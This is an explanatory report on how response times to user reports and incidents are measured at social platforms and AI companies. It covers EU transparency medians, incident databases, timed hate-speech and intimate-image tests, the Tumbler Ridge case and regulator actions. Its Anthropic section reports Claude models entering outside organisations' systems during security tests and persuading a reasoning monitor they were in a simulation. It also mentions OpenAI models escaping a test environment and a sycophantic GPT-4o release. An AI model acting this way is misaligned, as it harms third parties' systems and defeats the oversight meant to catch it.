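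Ranking platforms is much riskier, even within a single category, because one company may count refusals that another leaves out, or treat as a legal notice what another treats as an ordinary complaint. TikTok's median of 3.05 hours means that half of the hate speech reports it counted took about three hours or less. The count may exclude reports TikTok refused and can't include those it hadn't yet answered, so the median doesn't show that TikTok deals with hate speech within three hours.

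## What can be timed at AI companies today

Outsiders can time even less at AI companies than at social networks. Most AI companies publish counts, such as the number of accounts they banned, without the dates needed to calculate a delay. OpenAI is a partial exception because its EU report includes median times for handling notices. Databases of AI incidents don't supply these dates, since they rely on press stories, which rarely mention when a company first heard of a problem. A few cases have enough public dates for outsiders to reconstruct them. In two of these, from 2026, the longest delays were ones that a response-time figure would normally leave out.

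### What companies count

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute summarised what leading AI companies had published about incidents and misuse:

| Company | What it published | Response times listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts banned, appeals processed, child-safety reports, law enforcement requests, accounts of misuse | None |
| OpenAI | Regular accounts of misuse and the accounts it banned | None |
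| Google DeepMind | An account of how criminals and state-backed groups misused Gemini | None |
| Meta | Quarterly reports on its social platforms, but none on its most capable AI models | None |
| xAI | A stated aim of publishing updates on its risk policies | None |

The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies. OpenAI told the institute it has internal response plans, with staff on call and thresholds for escalating a problem, and aims to respond "in a rapid, coordinated way".

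OpenAI has since published more counts on its *Trust & transparency* page. The company says that in the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports, or about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. It also received 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The page gives no response times for either, though minutes could matter in an emergency request.

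OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 describes the process that leads to the child-safety reports. Software scans uploaded images and videos and temporarily removes anything that looks like child abuse material. A human moderator then decides whether it is illegal, and if so, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it. A slow review therefore delays telling the authorities that a child may be in danger, although the material stays off OpenAI's services in the meantime. The number of reports sent doesn't show how long the review takes.

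If companies published their average backlog along with their counts, outsiders could work out the average wait even without published response times. Suppose a company receives and decides 900 appeals against bans in a 90-day quarter, or 10 a day, and has 200 waiting on an average day. By Little's law, the average wait is 200 ÷ 10, or 20 days. An outsider who knew only the number of decisions couldn't tell whether the average wait was an hour or a year.

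It is also hard to find out who is responsible for acting on a report. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) reports that a December 2025 search of the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek found no named contact for responsible AI and no explanation of which employee, manager or board member was accountable for it.

People can flag content to OpenAI with buttons in ChatGPT and report illegal content through a web form. For other questions, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page directs European users to an AI chat interface and lists a telephone number. The company promises to respond "in a timely and proportionate manner" but does not give a number of hours.

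### The medians in OpenAI's EU report

Because ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA, OpenAI doesn't have to publish a median time to act on notices about it, but OpenAI reports medians anyway. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its search function, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build (GPTs), the company's developer forum and the video generator Sora. Published response times therefore now include those for notices about a chatbot.

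It is unclear from the letter whether each of these services has its own median. If OpenAI combined them, a low median might mostly reflect reports about forum posts, which a moderator can delete in a moment, and be a poor measure of how quickly OpenAI responds to reports of what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI's medians for broad categories can also mislead. Each category, such as the protection of minors, contains several narrower ones, and OpenAI takes the median of their medians without considering how many notices each received. Suppose a category has three parts. One receives 900 notices and has a median response time of 72 hours, while the other two receive two notices each and have medians of 20 minutes. The median for the whole category would be 20 minutes, even though 900 of the 904 notices were in the part with a median of 72 hours. With different numbers, the same method could make a company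 look much slower than it was.

OpenAI rounds a median of up to 30 minutes to "0 Hours", which doesn't matter much for most reports. It gives no median for a category with only one notice, although that median would be the easiest to interpret because it is just the time that one case took. OpenAI may withhold it for privacy, but a time in hours reveals little about who sent the notice.

The company sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if reviewers later find a different violation. It closes a notice without action if the content broke neither the law nor its rules. The letter doesn't specify whether these closed notices count toward the median time to act. The platforms' reports showed that this choice can change a median from an hour to more than a day. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025, so it had no response times to report for them.

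The company's definition of action matters more than any of this. In its 2024 report, OpenAI listed examples of what it does about violations: it closes accounts, disables links to shared conversations, blocks search results, and restricts or removes GPTs. These all act on something that a user or another website provided, and none changes how the model answers. If a mother reports that ChatGPT gave her son dangerous advice about a medicine, OpenAI could close her report within the hour while the model went on giving other people the same advice. In its 2025 figures for problems it found itself, OpenAI counts even a warning to a user under the heading for suspending the service.

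Despite these problems, a large rise in the median for one narrow category would be worth asking about if OpenAI keeps its method unchanged. The number of people affected is growing. OpenAI reported an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2026, up from 159 million for the six months to March.

### Flaws, bounties and repairs

Security researchers often report flaws through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find them. Ordinary software has customary deadlines for fixing such flaws, but deadlines are harder to apply to a fault in a model's behaviour because it may appear only sometimes, and people may disagree about whether it is a fault.

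*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, making flaws easier to reproduce and sort. Companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws, not only security flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerned.

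A complete report form would help with timing because it gives a clear moment of receipt, and a flaw that staff can reproduce would let them test whether the repair worked. If one report goes to four companies whose models share the flaw, outsiders can compare how long each took to respond to the same problem. This is much fairer than comparing companies that received different complaints.

The proposed broad scope matters because a company's rules can decide whether a report counts. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules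 of its bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

If Anthropic published response times only for reports that met its bounty rules, it could leave this one out, even though outsiders had got in and staff had to respond. It could instead count every report of a real flaw and mark the ones that broke the rules. A company has good reason to refuse payment for an unauthorised intrusion, since paying might encourage others, but it can do so and still include the report in its response times.

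Some companies also say how fast they can repair a model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the past year. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do the same with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Z.ai's 12 hours cover only the time after someone has decided to act, so a company could meet that target even if it had ignored complaints about the model for three months.

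### Incident databases

If companies don't publish response times, an outsider might try to calculate them from public records of incidents. The largest collections include the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from press stories. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk.

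The AI Incident Database gives a date for each incident and for each news story about it. The OECD monitor takes its dates from news coverage, and the MIT tracker takes its dates from the cases it sorts. None systematically records when the deployer received a report or when it acted. In Jane Doe's case, a database could give the dates of the picture and the news stories, but nobody could calculate time-to-action without the dates of her first complaint and X's removal of the picture. A researcher could find those dates for some incidents by reading the stories, but the sample would be small and limited to unusually well-documented cases.

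The sample would also be biased. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They point out that the press favours surprising or controversial events, that nearly all the stories are in English, and that a handful of people submitted hundreds of them. Even the number of stories about an incident is a poor guide to the attention it received. One frequent contributor said they stopped looking for more when new articles added nothing new or when they ran out of time.

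This could bias response times in either direction. A complaint that a company settles in an hour rarely becomes news, so the database probably contains too many slow cases. But press attention can make a company act quickly, as when sexualised images disappeared from Grok's website shortly after journalists asked about them. An average from the database would mix the two effects.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to record whether companies respond at all. They define a response as a public, official acknowledgement from whoever developed or deployed the system. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports tagged as responses, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% didn't meet the definition. That leaves about five. Most of the others described what victims, parents, politicians or other people did, or quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. Even if each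 of the five concerned a different incident, only about one in 200 incidents in the database had a response that met the definition.

The few official responses included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, a report on a security robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. The companies said they intended to improve, but Richards and colleagues found that they did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

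Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely:

| Who developed and deployed the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents tagged with a response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody known | 9.4% | 29% |

The second row looks odd because an unknown company can't respond. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged reports described how people other than the software's maker reacted. For example, after fake nude pictures of girls circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians called for new laws.

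Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month after one of its systems harmed an organisation, but after Tay's offensive posts it published a blog post promising to keep improving the technology. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and these differed in much more than the victim. If the pattern is real, one response-time figure for all reports could hide that a company answers business customers before ordinary users.

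A company may have responded to an incident even if the database has no tagged response. X removed Doe's picture without any public statement, and most successful responses to individual reports probably look like that. Wei and Heim add that these databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Until companies contribute their own dates, the database can show which incidents became public controversies but not how long people waited for help.

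### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that software had flagged the user's ChatGPT account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed calling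 the police before management decided against it. Global News and CJME reported the provincial government's account of the days after the shooting.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | She describes gun violence to ChatGPT; OpenAI's software flags the account, staff review it, and OpenAI bans it |
| After the ban | She uses a second account, which OpenAI doesn't detect |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
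| 11 February | Police name her; OpenAI meets a provincial official about a possible Canadian office and doesn't mention the account |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the province how to contact the federal police, the RCMP |
| 26 February | OpenAI tells the federal government that under its current rules it would refer the June account to the police |

These dates give several possible response times. OpenAI banned the account less than a month after the flagged conversations, and possibly only days after. It asked for a contact one day after the police named her. About eight months passed between the ban and that request. A standard time-to-action figure would include at most the first of these intervals, because the ban closed the case. It might leave out that one too, since OpenAI's software found the account and nobody outside the company had reported it.

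The case could have improved OpenAI's average response time even though the most important decision went wrong. A fast ban might still have mattered if it had kept her off ChatGPT. But she had a second account, which OpenAI didn't notice until after her name became public, so recording the ban as a completed action would also have been misleading.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province alleges the company's review team recommended telling the RCMP and its leaders refused. The province argues that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested these claims, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral in June. If the province is right about the recommendation, hiring more reviewers or tightening their deadline wouldn't have helped,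 because the reviewers had already recommended telling the police.

OpenAI's defence of its old threshold has some merit. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction, describe fantasies or ask about crimes in the news. With a lower threshold, the company would pass more private conversations to the police, mostly about people who would never hurt anyone. A very low threshold could also make the dangerous cases harder to spot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a weapon and a time.

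She dated that work to "several months" before the letter but did not say whether staff had reviewed accounts they had already banned. If they hadn't, a better rule would have applied only to new cases. A company that measures how long it takes to close each case has little reason to reopen old ones, and reopening them would make its figures worse.

Outsiders know that the flag, the review and the ban happened around June 2025, but not how many hours or days separated them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February 2026, opened an investigation in June after the company didn't comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. The company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The regulator was still waiting for the information more than eight months after first requesting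 it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has given much fuller dates for the incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic published a second account in September 2026, which adds a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July:

| | First three incidents | Fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | Earliest in April 2026 | January 2026 |
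| Anthropic found them | By 24 July | August |
| Anthropic notified those affected | From 27 July | By September, no date given |
| Anthropic published an account | 30 July | September |
| Longest time from occurrence to discovery | About three to four months | About six to eight months |

For the first three, notification began three days after discovery, two of them on a weekend, and publication came three days later. That is fast by the standards of most legal deadlines. But a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't cover the months before discovery, which were by far the longest part of the delay.

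There was also no incident report from which to measure a response time, because OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken out of a test environment prompted the review. Normally a victim's complaint would do that. The fact that a competitor's disclosure led to the review is a good argument for publishing incidents as well as response times.

Speed had drawbacks here too. Anthropic explained that it relied on an AI agent to search its records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of test runs with internet access, including the January incident. Staff found these runs only while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

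Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took their written reasoning as evidence that they believed it. By September it had concluded that the models were biased toward interpreting real systems as simulated and were reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims in July, and again cited its wish to disclose promptly.

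Anthropic still had reason to notify the affected organisations promptly, because they needed to know that someone had been in their systems and could act on that without an explanation of the model's reasoning. A company can warn people within days and label its explanation as provisional. But if a measure covered only the time to first notification, the July response would get full credit, even though the search was incomplete and the explanation later changed.

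After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. METR is doing its own investigation, with access to records and staff, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Its findings will test the timeline better than Anthropic's own account does, since outsiders can't otherwise check when the company first had evidence of a problem.

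Better monitoring could shorten discovery from months to minutes. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, and the ones designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A company that relied on the second set could report excellent response times and still not know about that incident, because it would have triggered no alert.

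Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that was reported from outside the company. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In its September account, Anthropic still listed an assessment of the case as planned. Anyone calculating the company's response times that month would have had to treat the report as censored, meaning that it had a known start but no end.

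## Tests in which outsiders send reports and time the answer

An outsider who sends a report knows when it was sent and can keep checking whether the company has replied or removed the post. The tester therefore has the date that is missing from the DSA database, and the company can't leave the case out of the tester's count. Outsiders can't see when a reviewer opens a report, so when sCAN, a group of organisations that monitor online hate, sent 484 reports to four social networks, its members recorded when the company acted or replied. If a company does neither, the tester can't tell whether a reviewer rejected the report or nobody read it.

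### Fifty images on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether X treated a nude picture differently depending on the form used to report it. They used AI to make a picture of each of five fictional women, then posted all five from each of ten new accounts. After waiting at least ten days to see whether X would remove any by itself, they reported half the posts as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. They wrote each report as if it came from the woman in the picture.

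| | Reported as copyright violation | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | None |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, mean 20.3 | More than 21 days, if ever |
| Accounts suspended | All five, temporarily | None |

American copyright law requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. In 2024 no federal law required the same for intimate images, so the nudity reports relied on X's own policy. X's policy was to suspend people who post such images immediately and permanently, but it took no action against the five accounts. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes that legal pressure works and that relying on platforms' goodwill does not.

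The result supports Li's view, but the two reporting routes differed in other ways besides the law behind them. The copyright form requires a link to the original picture, which a reviewer can compare with the post. X allows consensual nudity, so reviewers of nudity reports must decide whether the woman consented, and the test posts carried hashtags such as "#porn" that made them look like ordinary adult content. The nudity form also asks for official identification, and a fictional woman has no genuine identity document. If X checked identities, it may have had a reason to refuse these reports, but not to leave them unanswered.

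The women claiming copyright didn't exist, so the 25 claims X granted in about a day were all false. Li warns that platforms acting quickly under the Take It Down Act could likewise remove lawful posts.

Copyright is a poor remedy for many victims. A woman usually owns the copyright only in pictures she took herself, and if she sends X a copyright notice, X passes the name and address on it to the person who posted the picture.

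The sample was small. X removed all the copyright-reported posts of any one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removal times are closer to five independent measurements. X granted none of the 25 nudity reports, but that doesn't prove it never grants them. If it granted 11% of such reports, 25 in a row would still fail about one time in twenty. If it also handled these reports in five batches, the same would be true at a success rate of 45%. The pictures all showed young white women, and the posts averaged eight views over three weeks, so the test can't show how X treats other victims or a picture that is spreading. It also covers no other platform.

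The test of X also predates the 48-hour rule, which took effect in May 2026. X's app now has an option for reporting content under the Take It Down Act, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test using this option. Repeating it would be difficult because a valid request under the Act has to come from the person shown or someone acting on their behalf, so X could legally ignore a request from a fictional woman. Researchers might have to time requests that real victims were already making, with the victims' consent.

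### Seven rounds of hate-speech tests

The European Commission has run a much larger series of tests on hate speech. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code promising to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. To check this, charities and a few public bodies spend about six weeks reporting real posts that they consider illegal. They report first as ordinary users and, if the company ignores them, try again through a channel for trusted flaggers (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). Before the DSA, platforms granted trusted flagger status themselves.

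The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017) covers the first two rounds, and its 2018 and 2019 factsheets cover the next two. *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) and its 2021 and 2022 editions cover the rest. The last column of the table shows how much more often companies removed posts reported through the trusted channel.

| Round | Notices | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed | Trusted channel's lead (percentage points) |
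|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | About 600 | 40% | 28.2% | No overall figure |
| Spring 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% | 9.1 |
| Late 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Late 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% | 4.8 |
| Late 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% | 16.2 |
| Spring 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% | 13.5 |
| Spring 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 25.4 |

Testers can be mistaken about the law, so removing every post they report wouldn't necessarily be right. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the testers on 15.5% of cases and Instagram on 16.4%.

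The Commission took the trusted channel's growing lead in removals as a sign that companies treated ordinary users worse. That is plausible, but the two channels didn't receive the same mix of posts. Testers often used the trusted channel to resend posts that a company had left up the first time. Those posts may have been harder cases, but they also got a second chance at removal. Notices sent through the trusted channel also got more replies. In late 2017, Twitter answered 95.1% of them and 44.7% of the others.

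The 24-hour figures also look too high. In 2021 YouTube removed 58.8% of the reported content and replied to 7.3% of the notices, so testers could have seen a removal or a reply for at most 66.1% of notices. Yet the Commission reported that YouTube assessed 88.8% within 24 hours. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out notices with no visible outcome, though YouTube may have supplied some of the times itself. If those notices were left out, YouTube removed the content or replied within 24 hours for at most 59% of all notices.

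### Companies that know a test is coming

The Commission told companies roughly when each round would take place, but not the exact dates. Testers told Michalon that companies could also recognise a round from the unusual pattern of reports. One said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech. Michalon asked the testing groups to rate how well the results represented companies' usual behaviour, and their average score was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022.

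The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), to which many of the testers belong, ran tests without warning to check whether companies respond differently when they know about a test. Feijoo and Berecz (2021), in *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021*, describe one that began five days after the official round ended. Groups in five countries sent 658 reports. Compared with the official round in the same countries, the share assessed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower, and the share that received a reply was almost 20 points lower. The share removed was similar, at 60.5% compared with 62.8% in the official round. Knowing about the official test may have made companies answer sooner without much changing what they decided.

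The next year's results, in Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*, were less consistent:

| Platform | Within 24 hours, official round | Within 24 hours, unannounced | Removed, official round | Removed, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 42% | 36% | 61% | 61% |
| Instagram | 23% | 60% | 45% | 44% |
| TikTok | 82% | 74% | 49% | 58% |
| Twitter | 45% | 22% | 43% | 39% |
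| YouTube | 64% | 0% | 92% | 37% |

YouTube removed 37% of the posts but scored zero because the timing counted only replies, and it sent none. The percentages suggest that YouTube received only about 19 of the 269 reports. Instagram did much better when it had no warning of the test, which is hard to explain if companies simply try harder during tests.

Both unannounced tests came soon after an official round. If staff had put off their holidays until the official round was over, companies would have responded more slowly than usual in the following weeks, and the comparison would exaggerate how much they had sped up for the official round. Unannounced tests at random times of year would avoid this.

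Some reports never reached a reviewer. Testers who reported Instagram posts as ordinary users sometimes got an automatic message saying that Instagram was receiving too many reports to review theirs.

### The revised code

According to INACH, the Commission cancelled the official rounds in 2023 and 2024, and INACH and its partners ran their own tests instead. In January 2025 a revised code became part of the DSA's regulatory framework. Its signatories agree that, during a test of up to six weeks, they will review at least half of the testers' notices within 24 hours. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), very large platforms must also have independent auditors check each year whether they follow the code.

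In the first round, in November and December 2025, 41 testing organisations sent 3,356 notices. Companies reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The Commission warns that the method has changed too much to compare these results with those of 2022, when companies reviewed 64.4% of notices within 24 hours.

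The companies and the testers disagreed about which notices should count. Every company except X disputed a significant share of cases or classed them as errors, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel. Of the 362 notices TikTok received, only 241 were valid. It reviewed about 90% within 24 hours, whereas INACH (2026) put its rate at 77%. The two sources didn't cover exactly the same notices, but excluding invalid ones could explain much of the difference. It is fair to exclude a notice from a test of speed if the tester made a mistake, although ordinary users probably choose the wrong form even more often than specialists do.

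TikTok's results also cast doubt on its statement that it reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within a day. The same percentage appears in this test for notices sent through its designated channels, so the figure may cover a small set of expert notices rather than everything users flag.

Among the other companies, INACH found that Instagram reviewed 82% of notices within 24 hours. YouTube reviewed 20% in that time and showed no sign of ever reviewing 74%. Trusted partners had earlier got a larger share of posts removed than ordinary users, but at Meta this had reversed. Facebook removed 60% of the posts reported by ordinary users and 35% of those reported by trusted partners, and Instagram removed 39% and 17%. TikTok still removed slightly more of the posts reported by partners. The partners' cases would have been harder if testers again used the trusted channel for posts that had stayed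 up after a first report.

A European average can hide a complete failure in one country. Testers in Malta added translations to their reports, but the platforms took down none of the texts or videos in Maltese.

### Fast answers that leave the post up

INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises a test by digiQ, a Slovak organisation. TikTok assessed notices in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence. Facebook's median for notices from ordinary users was 41 days. When expert organisations used specialised channels, platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content. Judged by response time alone, TikTok would have ranked clearly first. digiQ considered the content illegal, but an independent reviewer would need to read the posts to determine whether TikTok was right to leave them up.

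Testers also have to decide what counts as removal. INACH's members found that X often blocked a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere. They saw this mostly in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. A tester in Madrid could therefore record a post as promptly removed while people in Mexico could still read it, unless the tester also checked from other countries.

A removal after a report doesn't prove that the report caused it. Human Rights Myanmar followed more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. On Facebook, half disappeared while the group was watching, and most of the rest stayed up even after it reported them and appealed. If the group had reported every post on the first day, it might have credited its reports with deletions that would have happened anyway. Testers can guard against this by leaving some similar posts unreported for a while, as long as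 the delay wouldn't endanger anyone.

Real victims also wait longer than testers do, because they first have to find the picture and then the right form. A test that starts when a trained researcher submits a complete form leaves out this time, as well as the difficulty and harm of reporting. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard found that platforms' systems for reporting intimate images were onerous and unclear. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), a study of how victims use such systems, found that the platforms' procedures added to the harm.

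### Testing without doing harm

The hate-speech testers report posts that are already public, so they don't add harmful material, but Li and colleagues had to create some. They checked each face with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure it didn't match a real person, and they did nothing to promote the posts. Still, the image models may have been trained on pictures of people who never agreed to it, and anyone on X could have come across the posts. The researchers' university classed the study as outside its ethics rules because it involved no human subjects, and the researchers took this as evidence that such reviews can settle little.

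Test reports also take up reviewers' time. Li and colleagues chose X partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures. X was receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so 25 more made almost no difference. At a smaller service such as Tumblr, 25 test reports would have added about a fifth to the notices received in the second half of 2025. No one should send a fake report of a suicide or an imminent attack, because it could delay help for someone in real danger.

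Realistic tests can create legal trouble for the people who run them. Li and colleagues put invented names and addresses on copyright forms, which are legal statements. They point to court rulings in favour of researchers who had set up fake profiles to look for discrimination on hiring websites. But those rulings concerned a computer-crime law and wouldn't necessarily protect someone who makes a false copyright claim. In Europe, a hotline that invented cases could temporarily lose its ability to report real ones under the DSA's rule on unfounded notices.

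Organisations that already send many real notices could avoid most of these problems by timing the responses. This is easier on some platforms than on others. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection group with trusted-flagger status, found that Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay offer a portal where it can follow each notice. Snapchat, Google, Telegram and WhatsApp give it a dedicated address or form but don't let it track what happens to a notice. The drawback is that the companies know who sent the notices, and may treat a recognised expert better than they would a stranger.

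### Chatbots and image generators

All of these tests examined platforms that host or pass on what people post. Li and colleagues used AI-generated pictures, but they tested X as the host, not the company behind the image generator. There may not yet be a comparable timed test of how a company responds to reports about its own chatbot or image generator.

Some of the difficulties would be smaller. A tester could get a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice in her own private conversation and report the advice without exposing anyone else to it. She would know exactly when she sent the report and when a reply arrived.

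Timing the repair would be harder, because she would have to keep asking the question. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous answer one time in five. If she asks ten times a day, an unrepaired model will give ten safe answers by luck about one day in nine, so she could easily record a repair that never happened. Asking 50 times a day would make that mistake very unlikely. She would also need to vary the wording and use other accounts, in case the company had blocked only her exact question or restricted only her account. Even then, the improvement might come from a routine update the company had planned before she wrote.

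## What regulators have penalised

Regulators can demand the internal records that outside testers lack, so they should be better able to prove that a company answers reports too slowly. Most of their cases so far have concerned other problems, such as reporting forms that are hard to use, poor risk assessments or missing public data. A few concern speed, but none of those seems to have ended in a ruling that a company was too slow.

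| Case | Main concern | Is speed at issue? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Meta's reporting and appeal forms | Poor reporting channel | No | Binding commitments, no fine |
| EU: Meta's scam advertisements | Weak prevention | No | Preliminary findings |
| EU: X's transparency | Missing or misleading public information | No | Fine, then an action plan |
| EU: X and Grok | Risk assessment and prevention | Possibly | Investigation |
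| UK: X and Grok | Illegal images | Yes, among other duties | Investigation |
| UK: X and hate or terrorist posts | Failure to act on reports | Yes | Targets agreed with X |
| US: Take It Down Act | Intimate images | Yes | Warning letters |
| US: Tesla's crash reports | Late notice to the regulator | Yes | Audit opened in August 2025 |

### Meta's reporting forms

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024. It announced its first findings in October 2025, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. It preliminarily found that Meta gave users neither a simple way to report illegal content nor an effective way to challenge moderation decisions. According to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026), the Commission had counted 11 to 20 clicks to report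 a post. Meta denied breaking the law but kept negotiating.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's proposed changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* explains. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the main ones:

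- Users will reach the reporting form within two clicks.
- The form will fill in the web address of the post and the name of a signed-in user.
- Users will choose a common category, such as fraud, and won't have to give a legal explanation.
- Meta will drop emotionally manipulative wording, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks its own rules.
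- People who appeal will get a text box for their reasons and can attach up to three files.

These changes make the reporting form faster to fill in, but none of them limits how long Meta may take to decide. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said they would make the processes "easier, faster and clearer". A faster form shortens the time between someone noticing a post and Meta receiving the report, which time-to-action doesn't include. It also helps people who would have given up after ten clicks without sending a report.

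Meta's published response times could get worse as a result. Easier forms should bring in more reports, and notices without a legal explanation may take longer to check. Separating illegal content from breaches of Meta's rules will also change which reports count as notices. Comparing Meta's median response times from before and after March 2027 may therefore suggest that the service has declined when it has become easier to use.

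### Scam advertisements and other EU cases

Three days after accepting Meta's commitments, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against the company in another case. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or altered pictures of public figures to promote false investments.

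The Commission's main complaint is that Meta didn't properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it, although the problem stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports. For example, Meta failed to detect fake accounts that scammers set up to post large numbers of advertisements, often automatically. The Commission also found the tools for reporting such advertisements inadequate. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and let users report these advertisements in bulk.

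It did not accuse Meta of taking too long to handle each report. A deadline would have been a weak remedy here, and checking who the advertiser is would do more. If a scammer's software can post a new advertisement every minute, users would still see a steady supply even if Meta removed each one an hour after a report.

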